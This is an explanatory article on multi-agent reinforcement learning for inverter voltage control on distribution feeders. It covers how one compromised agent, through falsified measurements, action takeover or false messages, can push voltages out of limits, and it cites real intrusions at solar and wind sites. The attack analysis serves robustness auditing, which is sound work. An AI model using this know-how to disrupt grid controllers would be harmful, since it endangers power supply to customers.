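# Compromised agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning voltage control

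## How learned inverter agents control voltage on a feeder

Multi-agent reinforcement learning voltage control keeps the voltage on a local electricity network within limits by giving many of the devices on it their own learned controllers. The devices are usually inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. Each controller, or agent, runs a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns measurements into a command for its inverter. Researchers train the policies on a simulated electricity network, and afterwards each agent acts separately on the measurements it receives.

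The inverters share wires, so the output of one changes the voltage at the others, and their controllers respond. This becomes a security problem when an adversary compromises an agent by falsifying its measurements or taking over its commands. The honest agents still run their intended policies on true measurements. The disturbance may fade along the line, or the honest agents' responses may amplify it. The outcome depends largely on how the grid and its controllers normally work.

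### Voltage and reactive power

A feeder is a line, usually branching like a tree, that carries power from a substation to customers. Loads and inverters connect to it at points called buses. Engineers express the voltage at a bus in per unit (p.u.), a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 p.u. is 5% above nominal. The usual limits are 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. *Multi-Agent Deep RL for Three-Phase Voltage Control and Balancing in Distribution Systems*, by Kandukuri, Liu and colleagues, takes these limits from the American standard ANSI C84.1-2020.

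Utilities built most feeders for power that flows one way, outward from the substation. Voltage drops along the wire as it does so, and the far end of the line sits lowest in the evening, when demand is heavy. Solar panels reverse this. At midday a street of houses may produce more than it uses, the surplus flows back towards the substation, and the voltage at the far end rises above the substation's. For one line between a substation at voltage v₀ and a single bus at voltage v, a standard approximation is

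v ≈ v₀ + (r·p + x·q) / v₀

Here r and x are the resistance and reactance of the line, p is the active power (the part that does work) that the bus sends into the line, and q is the reactive power. Reactive power, measured in VARs, does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. All quantities in the formula are in per unit.

For illustration, suppose v₀ is 1, r is 0.06 and x is 0.05. A bus that exports p = 1 sits at about 1.06 p.u., over the limit. If its inverter absorbs reactive power at q = −0.2, the voltage falls by 0.01 to 1.05. Cutting the solar output by a sixth would lower the voltage by the same amount, but that energy would be lost. Absorbing reactive power is less wasteful, though it takes up inverter capacity and the extra current heats the wires.

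On a real feeder, many buses share the same line, so a power injection at one changes the voltage at all of them. Engineers collect these effects in a table called the sensitivity matrix. Wang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* that the effect weakens with distance. They also explain that inverters have become attractive for voltage control because the older equipment, tap-changing transformers and capacitor banks, is often at the substation and may do little for the far end of the line. This equipment also takes minutes to hours to act, which is too slow for passing clouds.

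### The fixed rule that learned controllers compete with

The simplest way to control voltage with an inverter is a fixed local rule, called droop control or volt-var control. The inverter measures the voltage at its own terminals and sets its reactive power according to a curve made of straight segments. Typically, it neither absorbs nor injects reactive power near 1.0 p.u. Above an upper threshold, it absorbs reactive power in proportion to the excess voltage, q = −k·(v − v_upper), where the slope k is the gain. Below a lower threshold, it injects reactive power in proportion to the shortfall. The curve is flat at both ends, where the inverter has reached its maximum reactive power. Such behaviour is close to a legal requirement in some places. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Data-Driven Control, Optimization, and Decision-making in Active Power Distribution Networks*,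 that IEEE Standard 1547-2018 requires inverter-based resources to contribute reactive power to support grid voltage.

Droop needs no communication and anyone can read the curve, but it uses only one measurement. An inverter near the substation, where the voltage is fine, sits idle while one at the far end runs at its limit, and the rule doesn't account for power losses. A central computer can instead solve an optimal power flow problem to find the reactive outputs that minimize losses while keeping every bus within limits. This works well if the computer has an accurate model of the feeder and enough time. But utilities' records of their own networks are often incomplete or wrong, according to Yu and colleagues, and large problems take too long to solve in real time.

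Learned agents are meant to achieve some of the quality of the central solution while acting about as fast as the local rule. Each agent still acts on limited measurements, but its policy has been trained using results from the whole feeder.

### Reinforcement learning with many agents

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. A single program could in principle control every inverter on a feeder, but it would need every measurement and a link to every device. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead splits the task among several programs, called agents.

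Researchers usually write the split task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step the feeder is in some state s, meaning all its loads, solar outputs and voltages. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ, which covers only part of that state, and its policy πᵢ selects an action aᵢ. All the actions together, along with changes in weather and demand, produce the next state. Every agent then receives the same reward r(s, a), where a stands for the actions of all of them. The aim is a set of policies that maximizes the expected value of

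r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Two features of this definition matter once an agent is compromised. All agents share the same reward, so the definition cannot represent an agent that works against the others. It does allow for faulty measurements, but Wang and colleagues model the faults as Gaussian noise, the random error of a meter, rather than as errors chosen to do damage.

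Learning from partial observations is hard because an agent's own data don't show whether its action or another agent's caused a drop in reward. The common solution is centralized training with decentralized execution. Training takes place in a simulator where all the data are available, so the learning procedure can use information from every agent. In operation, each agent acts on its own observations. Most methods of this kind train two types of network, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation and is used only during training, to improve the actor.

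Three families of algorithm recur in the voltage literature:

- **MADDPG** (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) gives each agent a critic that takes in the observations and actions of all agents, and shifts each actor towards actions that its critic scores higher.
- **MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) uses a central critic to estimate the value of the overall state, and keeps each new policy close to the previous one.
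- **Independent learners**, such as IDDPG and IPPO, train each agent on its own observations and treat the other agents as part of the environment, which therefore keeps changing as they learn.

In the MADDPG update, which Kandukuri and colleagues set out in full, the critic scores an action by adding the immediate reward to its estimate of future rewards. It computes that estimate by taking every agent's next action from a slowly updated copy of that agent's policy. Centralized training therefore scores agent 3's actions on the assumption that agents 1 and 2 will act as they were trained to.

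"Decentralized execution" covers a range of arrangements. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025), each agent trains independently and uses its own household's power and voltage data. The paper notes that this approach is difficult because changes at neighbouring buses alter the voltage an agent is trying to hold. Kandukuri's agents also receive voltages from their own zone and from buses they monitor jointly with another agent, the other agents' previous actions, and one figure for the whole network. Those values must be transmitted to the agents, and each is a further input that could be false.

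### The Active Voltage Control benchmark

Before 2021, each research group tended to test its own method on its own network. At the NeurIPS conference that year, Wang and colleagues published an open simulator with a common task, now widely known as the Active Voltage Control benchmark. The benchmark has three networks, and each solar inverter in them is an agent.

| Network | Control regions | Agents | Largest action, c |
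|---|---|---|---|
| 33-bus | 4 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 141-bus | 9 | 22 | 0.6 |
| 322-bus | 22 | 38 | 0.8 |

The demand data cover 232 Portuguese electricity consumers over three years, and the solar data come from Elia, the Belgian grid operator. Solar capacity is very high by design, at 2.5 to 4 times the rated load. The agents act every three minutes, and a training episode lasts 240 steps, or half a day. With the benchmark's discount factor of 0.99, a reward five hours ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

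An agent's observation covers its whole region. *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest list of what it contains. For each bus in the region, the agent receives the load's active and reactive power, the voltage magnitude and phase angle, and a flag for whether a solar unit is present. For buses with solar, it also receives the unit's active and reactive output. In the benchmark's design, the network owner collects these measurements and sends the full set to every agent in the region. A false value would therefore reach several agents if it entered at the collection point, but only one if it entered a single agent's copy.

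The output is a single number a between −c and c, the fraction of the inverter's available reactive power to use. The reactive power is

q = a·√(s² − p²)

where s is the inverter's rated capacity and p its present solar output. A positive a injects reactive power and a negative a absorbs it. The benchmark's inverters have a capacity 20% above the maximum solar output. For a unit with 1 MW of panels and c = 0.8, this allows about 0.53 MVAR at full sun and 0.96 MVAR at night, when the whole capacity is free. An adversary who takes over the agent's output inherits the same range, provided that something other than the policy enforces it. The range is almost twice as wide in the dark.

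The reward that all agents share is

r = −(average over buses of l(vᵢ)) − α·(average over agents of |qᵢ|)

The first term penalizes voltages away from 1.0 p.u., the second penalizes reactive power use as a stand-in for losses, and α is 0.1. The shape of the voltage penalty l strongly affects how the agents behave. A penalty proportional to the deviation pushes them to use reactive power to correct harmless deviations. A squared penalty is gentler near 1.0 but makes them slow to correct a real violation. Wang and colleagues propose a bowl shape, shallow inside the limits and steep outside. The proportional penalty did best on the 33-bus network, the bowl on the 141-bus network and the squared penalty on the 322-bus network.

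The averaging in the first term may understate the harm a compromised agent does. On the largest network, each bus has a weight of about 1/322 in the voltage penalty, so a serious violation at one bus hardly changes the reward. The benchmark's other main measure, the controllable rate, is stricter. It is the share of time steps at which every bus is within limits, but it doesn't show how large a violation was or where it occurred.

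In the original tests of seven algorithms, run without interference, MADDPG and the related MATD3 generally did well on all three networks. The independent learner IDDPG ranked in the middle. MAPPO and IPPO did poorly, which the paper attributes to updates too cautious for the fast changes on a feeder. The paper also compares MADDPG with droop control and optimal power flow at one difficult bus on a summer day and a winter day. On the 33-bus network, all three methods kept that bus within limits, and the learned agents' losses were between those of droop control and optimal power flow. The learned behaviour often resembled droop control. In the winter case on the 322-bus network, however, the agents moved reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased both losses and voltage deviation. The paper concludes that the method "fails to outperform droop control significantly" and adds that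 the droop gain it used may not have been the best available, so the comparison if anything favours the learned agents.

Later results are modestly better. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer set of power-system simulations, independent learners cut losses to 0.1974 MW, against 0.2031 MW for droop and 0.2052 MW with no control. Every method, including no control, had violations at or near zero on that test, so the result only concerns efficiency. Kandukuri and colleagues report that three agents eliminated all violations on a 13-bus feeder, compared with 13.2 per day under their baseline. But the baseline balanced the three phases of the supply and did not regulate voltage levels, and the agents let the imbalance rise from zero to 2.37%. The researchers also expect measurement noise to widen the very narrow voltage band they obtained.

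Researchers have since used the benchmark to test robustness as well. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use all three of its networks and list it among their "real-world environments". The phrase refers to the origin of the data, as the feeder itself is a computer model.

### Voltage control in an islanded microgrid

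Several studies of attacks on learned voltage controllers use an islanded microgrid instead of a feeder. A microgrid is a small network with its own generation that can disconnect from the main grid, and it is islanded while disconnected. Its control is usually layered. Primary control acts within each inverter in fractions of a second and shares the load among them, commonly by lowering an inverter's voltage as its reactive output rises. Engineers use the name droop for both this rule and volt-var control on a feeder, but in volt-var control the voltage determines the reactive power. Primary control leaves the voltage slightly off its nominal value, and secondary control corrects this by shifting each inverter's voltage reference. Tertiary control sets how much each generator produces to save money.

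A learned agent for secondary control in an islanded microgrid typically outputs a correction to a voltage reference, while a feeder agent in the benchmark outputs an amount of reactive power. The microgrid agent also often relies on messages from neighbouring inverters. The physical difference is larger. The benchmark treats the substation as a source of constant voltage and unlimited power, so the voltage there stays fixed whatever a misbehaving inverter does. An islanded microgrid has no such source. Its inverters create the voltage together, so a false reference at one of them can shift the voltage across the whole microgrid. Attack results from a microgrid can show how learned policies react to false data, but the size of the voltage error there is a poor estimate of the error on a feeder.

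### Whether utilities use such controllers

As of late 2026, no utility appears to use learned multi-agent control of inverters on a feeder in routine operation. The great majority of the research uses simulation, and the rest is laboratory work and pilots.

A review by Yu and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of the equipment makers Siemens and GE Vernova, describes "a significant divide" between industrial practice and academic work. Glover and Dubey (2025), in *Learning Volt-VAR Droop Curves to Optimally Coordinate Photovoltaic (PV) Smart Inverters*, write that machine-learning methods are "not yet accepted at utility-scale", mainly because of safety concerns and because operators cannot easily interpret them. In the related field of household energy management, *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) reports that its authors knew of no multi-agent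 reinforcement learning algorithm in a real-world setting. In February 2026, *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026) still treated practical use on real networks as an open problem.

Of the obstacles that Yu and colleagues list, limited observability is the most relevant to the benchmark. Its agents receive readings from every bus in their region, but real feeders have too few sensors to provide them. Feeders also change as the utility switches lines and customers add panels, and a policy trained on the old layout is not guaranteed to work on the new one. A learned controller can also perform worse on real equipment than in simulation, even when the simulator is good. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a learned controller for an industrial heat and power plant, a different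 task from voltage control. In simulation it ran at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for a rule-based controller. In a short trial of three days on the real plant, it was the more expensive of the two, at 8.6 cents against 8.3.

Some projects have gone beyond simulation. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype that its developers installed in the control center of Jiangsu's electric power company in China, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. That is central control of a large grid, which is very different from control by separate agents at inverters. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government lab, has been testing AI-based voltage control of inverters, batteries and solar units. In *Sandia Labs working to boost a resilient grid with AI*, Shein (2026) reported in July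 that this work had moved from simulation to the laboratory. There has also been some work in the field, since the announcement of an NM EPSCoR talk, *Demonstrating Learning-based Volt-Var Control and Optimization in Distribution Grids*, lists "field experiences" with AI on distribution grids among its topics.

Utilities do use more conventional forms of coordinated voltage control. National Grid has several years' experience deploying centralized and decentralized volt-VAR optimization, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *National Grid-Modernizing the Grid with Volt-VAR Optimization* (2026). The term covers any method of coordinating voltage equipment, so a utility's use of it is not evidence of learned agents. Some utility engineers are taking part in research on learned agents, though. *Attention-Enhanced Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-Based Volt-VAR Control* (2026), which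 studies inverters that each have only partial measurements, has an author at a supply bureau of Guangdong Power Grid. Because so little equipment in the field is run by learned agents, researchers have to rely on simulations for almost all their measurements of compromised agents.

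## Ways of compromising one agent

Researchers simulating a compromised agent must first decide what the adversary controls. The adversary might falsify the agent's measurements, its commands or, in some designs, the data it sends to other agents. Each choice leaves different parts of the system working properly.

### Observations, actions and messages

In an observation perturbation, the adversary adds a false change δ to the measurements that agent i receives. The policy stays intact and computes its action from the falsified input:

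aᵢ = πᵢ(oᵢ + δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the size of the change, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest size the test allows. The other agents still receive true measurements, and the adversary cannot alter the feeder itself. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) makes this explicit in its model of attacks on learned grid controllers, where the grid's next state follows from its true state even when the controller receives a false one. A false reading therefore affects voltages only through the agent's response. If the voltage at a bus is 1.055 p.u. but the agent receives 1.045, it may absorb too little reactive power and leave a real violation uncorrected.

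The most common measure of the size of δ is the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single entry. Another is the L1 norm, the sum of all the changes without regard to sign. Chen and colleagues' definition also covers the number of altered entries. The same attack can seem much larger under one measure than under another. For example, a maximum-norm budget of 0.01 allows a total change of 0.5 on an observation with 50 entries.

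On a feeder, an operator would also tolerate more error in some entries than in others. A 0.05 p.u. change in a voltage reading is the whole distance from nominal to the limit, but a 5% error in a household's demand reading would hardly stand out. In one test, Chen and colleagues altered only the demand and renewable generation values, by at most 5%, and the learned voltage controller's reactive power commands still shifted a lot. They report that the resulting power flows exceeded the safe operating range by more than three times as much as under model-based control.

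Researchers keep δ small because the adversary presumably wants to get past the operator's checks for bad data. The budget ε stands in for what those checks would let through. Unless someone has compared it with a real check, it is hard to know whether a given ε is generous or strict.

In an action takeover, the adversary's choice ãᵢ replaces the policy's output:

aᵢ = ãᵢ, where −c ≤ ãᵢ ≤ c

The inverter's physical range constrains the adversary, and c is the benchmark's limit on the action. The adversary does not need to falsify measurements, so every agent on the feeder still receives true ones. These measurements include the voltage shifts caused by the compromised inverter, and the honest agents react to them as they would to any real change. Some tests use a weaker version, in which the adversary can move the action only a limited distance from the policy's output.

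Adversaries can also falsify the messages that agent i sends. If mᵢⱼ is the message from agent i to agent j, and μ is the false change to it, then agent j acts on

aⱼ = πⱼ(oⱼ, mᵢⱼ + μ), where ‖μ‖ ≤ ε

Agent i may control its own inverter correctly while sending false values to other agents. The wrong actions then come from the receiving agents, whose own policies and meters work correctly. Mathematically, this perturbs the observation of every agent that uses the message, but only in the entries that agent i supplies. In practice, it differs from perturbing a single agent's observations because one false value can mislead several agents at once, and a receiver can check that value only if its own meters cover the same quantity.

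An attacker can compromise an agent through data from other agents only in designs where agents share data. Kandukuri's agents and many microgrid agents rely on such data, but the agents in the Active Voltage Control benchmark send each other nothing.

### Why a takeover reaches further

With an observation perturbation, the adversary can only obtain actions that the policy would choose for some input close to the true one. The set of these reachable actions is

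Rᵢ(oᵢ, ε) = { πᵢ(oᵢ + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The set of reachable actions always lies within the range from −c to c and usually covers only part of it. If the policy's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, then every reachable action is within L·ε of the intended one. For droop control, L is the gain k away from the flat ends of the curve.

A learned policy has many inputs, and the adversary may be able to shift them all at once. For example, a policy might add up 40 inputs, each with a weight of 0.25 or −0.25. If a maximum-norm budget lets the adversary change each input by up to 0.01, they can move the action by 0.0025 by changing one input and by 0.1 by changing all 40 in the harmful direction.

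On the benchmark's 1 MW solar unit at full sun, changing the action by 0.1 changes reactive power by about 0.07 MVAR. Suppose the unit is lowering a high voltage with an action of −0.6, which absorbs about 0.40 MVAR. An adversary who falsifies the unit's observations can cut this to 0.33 MVAR. An adversary who takes over the action can make the unit inject 0.53 MVAR, which raises the voltage instead of lowering it. That is a change of 0.93 MVAR, 14 times as large as the change from falsified observations.

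The ratio depends on how steep the policy is. Because neural networks are nonlinear, a trained policy may be nearly flat for most inputs and very steep for a few. Where a policy goes from full absorption to full injection within 0.01 p.u. of voltage, an attacker who can slightly falsify the voltage reading has as much control over the inverter's output as one who has taken over the agent. Testers therefore have to examine the trained policy to determine how exposed an agent is to false measurements, since the inverter's rating only sets an upper limit on the effect.

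An attacker who takes over an agent can choose any action that false observations could induce, so the worst takeover is always at least as harmful as the worst perturbation of that agent's observations. Takeover tests therefore give an upper bound on the harm from perturbed observations, and they are simpler to run because the tester does not have to search for false inputs. The bound does not cover false messages or false values at a shared collection point, because those also change the actions of other inverters.

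### What the adversary knows

The damage an adversary can do with a given budget depends partly on what they know. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) ranks attacks by the access they require. The most demanding attacks require the policy's weights, the numbers that define the neural network, which let the adversary calculate which change to the input moves the output furthest. Without the weights, the adversary might build a substitute model that imitates the policy, either by training one in the same simulator or by learning from records of the agent's observations and actions. False inputs that work on the substitute often work on the original. An adversary with still less access has only samples of the observations, or no information at all.

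Andam and colleagues argue that the more access an attack scenario requires, the less plausible it is. In their view, stealing a company's policy weights would already count as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to power systems. Because operators guard their control software and manufacturers treat the inner workings of inverters as trade secrets, they assume only that the adversary can observe the controller's inputs and see how it responds to altered ones.

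An attacker with limited knowledge can still do serious harm. Andam and colleagues needed only 1,000 samples of observations to seriously disrupt cooperating agents, while some earlier methods had needed millions. They tested their method on 22 tasks from three benchmarks, but it gives several compromised agents conflicting views of the same situation, so the result has little bearing on a single compromised inverter.

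There is a good case for giving the simulated adversary in an audit the policy weights, which the system's owner already has. An adversary can ignore any information it doesn't need, so the greatest possible damage with full knowledge is at least as large as with partial knowledge. A system that passes this test therefore doesn't depend on its weights staying secret. Chen and colleagues add that a perturbation can also represent the worst possible measurement error, or the worst error in the operator's estimate of the grid's state. The audit then establishes whether any error within the budget could cause a violation, regardless of what anyone knows or intends.

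A worst-case result poorly predicts what a typical intruder would achieve. It also depends on finding the worst perturbation. If the search misses it, the system looks safer than it is, which nearly happened in the first well-known experiment on the subject.

### The StarCraft experiment of 2020

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compromised one agent on a five-unit team in the strategy game StarCraft II. The team had two units called Stalkers and three called Zealots, and it fought an enemy team with the same units. Its agents used centralized training with decentralized execution, as many inverter agents do. The compromised agent was a Stalker, and the other four agents kept running their trained policies.

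They began with takeovers to find out how much damage the Stalker could do. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to train a new Stalker policy to minimize the team's reward. They ran 500 games for each way of choosing the Stalker's actions.

| Source of the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random choice | 11.10 | 3.4% |
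| The action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| A policy trained to harm the team | 9.39 | 0% |
| The same, steered away from actions that are hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

Next, they restored the Stalker's original policy and falsified its observations so that it would choose the harmful actions itself. The most effective version of this attack cut the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as direct control did (10.65), and the team again won no games.

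The budget helps to explain why. Lin and colleagues found that the search for a suitable false input sometimes failed when the agent's network scored the harmful action far below its top-scoring action. But the Stalker didn't have to cause the most harmful action at every moment. The policy in the last row of the table learned to avoid hard-to-induce actions and concentrate on the moments that mattered. This slightly increased the damage from false observations and reduced the average change they required from 9.01 to 8.33 in the L1 norm.

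Whether an L1 change of 8.33 was small depends on how it was distributed across the Stalker's observation, which had 96 entries, each between −1 and 1. Spread evenly, the change would be about 0.09 per entry, or 4% of the range. But the method altered entries two at a time, and the L1 norm doesn't prevent the change from being concentrated in a few of them. Moving four entries from one end of their range to the other would account for 8 of the 8.33. A voltage reading that changed this much would be conspicuous, but the experiment included no check for bad data.

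The results also support the warning about weak searches. When the researchers used a simple, standard method to choose false inputs, the team still won 28.7% of its games, compared with 3.4% when the Stalker acted at random. An auditor who tried no stronger method would have concluded that false observations were a much smaller threat than a malfunctioning agent.

### Whether the result carries over to inverters

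The StarCraft result, in which false observations and takeover had almost the same effect (10.62 against 10.65), probably doesn't carry over in full to voltage control. A StarCraft agent chooses from a short list of actions, so a small change in its input can switch it from attacking to moving away. An inverter's action is a continuous number. Unless the policy is very steep, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so the gap between false observations and takeover should be much wider than in StarCraft.

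The Stalker did its damage mostly by deserting. It moved away from its team at the start, hid until the others were nearly beaten, and then approached the enemy to be killed. Random actions alone accounted for 8.90 of the 10.65 points the team lost in the worst case, so most of the harm came from lacking a competent fifth member. The nearest equivalent on a feeder is an inverter that stops helping, and the benchmark's networks have between 6 and 38 inverters to share the work. A hostile inverter can do more harm by pushing the voltage the wrong way, but its rating limits how hard it can push. The damage is also easier to reverse than the death of a Stalker, which lasts for the rest of the game. Once an inverter stops supplying reactive power, that power no longer affects the voltage, except through any reaction it has set off in the other controllers.

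Inverters look more exposed for other reasons. Voltage limits are thresholds, so when a bus is already at 1.049 p.u., even a slight loss of support puts it over the limit. Chen and colleagues' 5% perturbations substantially changed a learned controller's reactive power, which suggests that trained policies can be sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Lin and colleagues' broader hypothesis, that cooperation itself makes a team more vulnerable to the failure of one member, doesn't depend on the type of action. Later studies examined this hypothesis by looking at how agents come to depend on their teammates.

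For an inverter, the damage from false observations needs to be measured separately from the damage an attacker can do by controlling its actions directly. Testers can run both attacks on the same inverter under the same conditions, with the limit on changes to observations stated in physical units, and compare the worst voltages. If the two results are close, either the policy is too sensitive to small changes in its observations or the limit is too loose. The details of the reachable set, the actions that false observations can induce, should show which.

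### Intrusions at solar and wind sites

Intruders have reached the control equipment of real solar and wind sites. In the best-documented case, an adversary attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on 29 December 2025, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer security incidents. The intruders reached the substations that connect the farms to the grid and damaged the units that the distribution operator uses to supervise them. The operator could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating.

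CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* acknowledges that the intruders had enough access to go further and put the farms' electricity production at risk, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish power system at the time. That judgement does not cover how a hostile site could affect the voltage on its own local line, which is the harm that matters for a feeder.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes another attack in the same campaign, on a heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, but the operators responded quickly and customers kept their heating.

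The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) repeated the Polish findings in an alert to American operators in February 2026. CyberScoop's *After major Poland energy grid cyberattack, CISA issues warning to U.S. audience* quotes the agency as saying that the grid operator "could not control or monitor" the sites as intended, although they continued to produce power. The article also cites Dragos, an industrial security company, which called the Polish attack the first major cyberattack on distributed energy resources, the small, scattered plants being added to power grids. Dragos said that these sites are numerous, need extensive remote connections and often receive less security investment than large plants.

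On 27 August 2026, a control center in Chile detected an intrusion and asked for the forced disconnection of Huatacondo, a 103 MW solar plant in the north of the country. 24 Horas' *Ciberataque mantiene desconectado hace casi tres meses al parque fotovoltaico Huatacondo* (2026) reported that the plant and its battery were still offline on 18 November. A substation and two thermal power plants lost supervision and remote control on the same day as the intrusion. Chile's grid coordinator recorded the Huatacondo event as a cyberattack, according to Diario Financiero's *Coordinador Eléctrico registró ciberataque en planta solar Huatacondo* (2026).

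These are all much larger sites than a rooftop inverter on a residential feeder. There is no comparable incident for small installations, but Denmark's SektorCERT, which monitors cyber threats to critical infrastructure, considers solar sites a vulnerable way into the energy sector and small private ones especially exposed, as Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) reported in November.

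Nothing indicates that a learned controller was involved in any of these incidents. The equipment CERT Polska lists at the Polish farms is conventional: remote terminal units, protection relays, operator displays and communication devices. According to these accounts, the intruders destroyed equipment and cut off communication, or caused an operator to take a plant offline. The accounts include no case of intruders feeding a controller slightly false measurements. The incidents make an action takeover plausible, because people who can destroy a site's control equipment may also be able to misuse it. The evidence for carefully budgeted observation perturbations so far comes from research.

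The Polish case also casts some doubt on the assumption that only one agent is compromised. Lin and colleagues defended it by arguing that an adversary might get into one node of a distributed system without being able to affect them all. In Poland, one adversary damaged equipment at about 30 sites in a day. An adversary who controls several inverters can do at least as much harm as one who controls any single one of them, so measurements on a single compromised agent may understate the harm from a coordinated intrusion.

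## How far one inverter's reactive power moves voltages

Regardless of how an adversary gains influence over an inverter, the feeder responds only to the inverter's power output. The first step in tracing a disturbance is therefore to find its direct effect, which is how much the inverter's reactive power changes the voltage at each bus while all other controllers hold their outputs fixed. *Adversarial Attacks to Distributed Voltage Control in Power Distribution Networks with DERs* (Ju and Lin, 2018) calls this the "immediate damage". In the Active Voltage Control benchmark, agents act every three minutes, so the direct effect is the whole effect until the honest agents next act.

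### A linear formula for the whole feeder

The approximation for a single line extends to a whole feeder if we ignore the power the wires lose as heat. The power flowing through any line then equals what the buses beyond it consume, minus what they generate. The voltage drop along each line is the resistance times the active power flow plus the reactance times the reactive power flow. A tree-shaped feeder has only one route from the substation to each bus, so the voltage at a bus is the substation voltage minus the drops along that route.

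Suppose an inverter at bus j injects one more unit of reactive power. The substation then sends out one unit less, so the flow falls by one unit on every line between the substation and bus j and stays the same on all other lines. The voltage at another bus, i, rises only to the extent that the route from the substation to bus i shares those lines.

In symbols, let the substation voltage be 1 p.u., and let P and Q be the active and reactive power flowing away from the substation on a line ℓ. Let pₖ and qₖ be the net power that bus k injects. Then

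P_ℓ = −Σ pₖ and Q_ℓ = −Σ qₖ, summing over the buses k beyond line ℓ

Vᵢ = 1 − Σ (r_ℓ·P_ℓ + x_ℓ·Q_ℓ), summing over the lines ℓ on the route to bus i

Substituting the first line into the second and collecting the terms for each bus gives

V = Rp + Xq + 1

Here V, p and q are columns with one entry per bus, and 1 is a column of ones. Entry Xᵢⱼ of the sensitivity matrix X is the total reactance of the lines shared by the routes to bus i and bus j. R is the same matrix for resistance, and it gives the effect of active power. *Reverse and Forward Engineering of Local Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (Zhou, Farivar and colleagues, 2018) gives the full derivation.

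The exact equations, known as DistFlow, contain terms that the linear version leaves out. For a line from bus i to bus j, the exact voltage relation is

Vᵢ² − Vⱼ² = 2(r·P + x·Q) − (r² + x²)(P² + Q²)/Vᵢ²

The last term comes from the current in the line, which also causes the losses. The linear version, LinDistFlow, drops this term and replaces Vᵢ² − Vⱼ² with 2(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), which is nearly the same when both voltages are close to 1. Zhu and Liu (2015), in *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power*, put the error from ignoring losses at about 1%. They estimate that the substitution adds an error of about 0.25% when voltages are 5% from nominal and 1% when they are 10% away. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) still uses LinDistFlow to design its learned controller.

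### The shared-path rule

A feeder with one fork shows how the rule works. Suppose a trunk with a reactance of 0.02 p.u. runs from the substation to bus 1. One branch, with a reactance of 0.03, continues to bus 2, and another, with a reactance of 0.01, continues to bus 3. The sensitivity matrix is then:

| Voltage at | Injection at bus 1 | Injection at bus 2 | Injection at bus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
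| Bus 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bus 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Bus 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If an adversary makes the inverter at bus 2 inject 0.1 p.u. of reactive power, the voltage rises by 0.005 p.u. at bus 2 but by only 0.002 p.u. at buses 1 and 3. Buses 2 and 3 share only the trunk, so lengthening the branch to bus 2 would increase the effect at bus 2 without changing the effect at bus 3.

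An inverter near the substation shares only a short path back to it with any other bus, so it changes distant voltages little. An inverter far out on a branch has a long path, and it changes voltages most at its own end of the branch. If other controllers don't react, no voltage changes more than the one at the compromised inverter's own bus, because no bus can share more than the inverter's whole path. Buses beyond the inverter also share that whole path, so their voltages change by the same amount.

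If two branches meet only at the substation, the entries of X that link them are zero, as Zhou and colleagues point out. An adversary on one branch then has no direct effect on the other's voltages. This assumes that the substation's voltage is constant. If the voltage is instead held constant on the grid side of the substation's transformer, all the branches share the transformer, and its reactance adds the same small amount to every entry of X.

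Sensitivities computed for a real feeder follow the same pattern. Russell, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control*, calculated them for two nodes of a feeder in Vermont by making tiny changes to the reactive power and solving the exact equations each time. Reactive power at the first node moved the two voltages by 1.5504 and 1.5505 p.u. per unit, and reactive power at the second moved them by 1.5504 and 1.6144. The shared path accounts for 96% of the second node's sensitivity to its own reactive power, so an adversary there would disturb the first node's voltage almost as much as its own. The effects of each node on the other, 1.5505 and 1.5504, would be equal in the linear model, where X is symmetric.

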